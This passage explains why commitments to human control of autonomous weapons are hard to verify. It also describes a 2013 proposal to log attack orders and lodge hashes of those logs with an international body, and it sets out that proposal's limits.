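Promises about human control of weapons are much harder to check than missile numbers were during the missile race, when satellites could count launchers. Two drones of the same type can look identical even though one waits for an operator's approval and the other attacks by itself, because the difference may be a single setting. Inspectors who read the code would learn how to defeat the drone, which no army would allow. The drone's owner could also install different software as soon as the inspectors left.

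Even if inspectors visited a command post, they could confirm only that a person has to approve each attack, not whether that person has the time or information to refuse. The reported failures before the strike on Minab happened in a system that had humans at every important step.

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, suggested a partial way to check whether states were obeying a ban on autonomous weapons. A weapon would record who ordered each attack and what that person could see. The state would keep the record secret but give an international body a hash of it, a short code computed from the record that would no longer match if the record were altered. If another country later accused the state of using an autonomous weapon, the state could release the record and the body could check it against the hash. This would help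 an honest government prove its compliance after a disputed attack, but it would do much less to expose a dishonest one, which could stage the approval or leave the attack out of its records.
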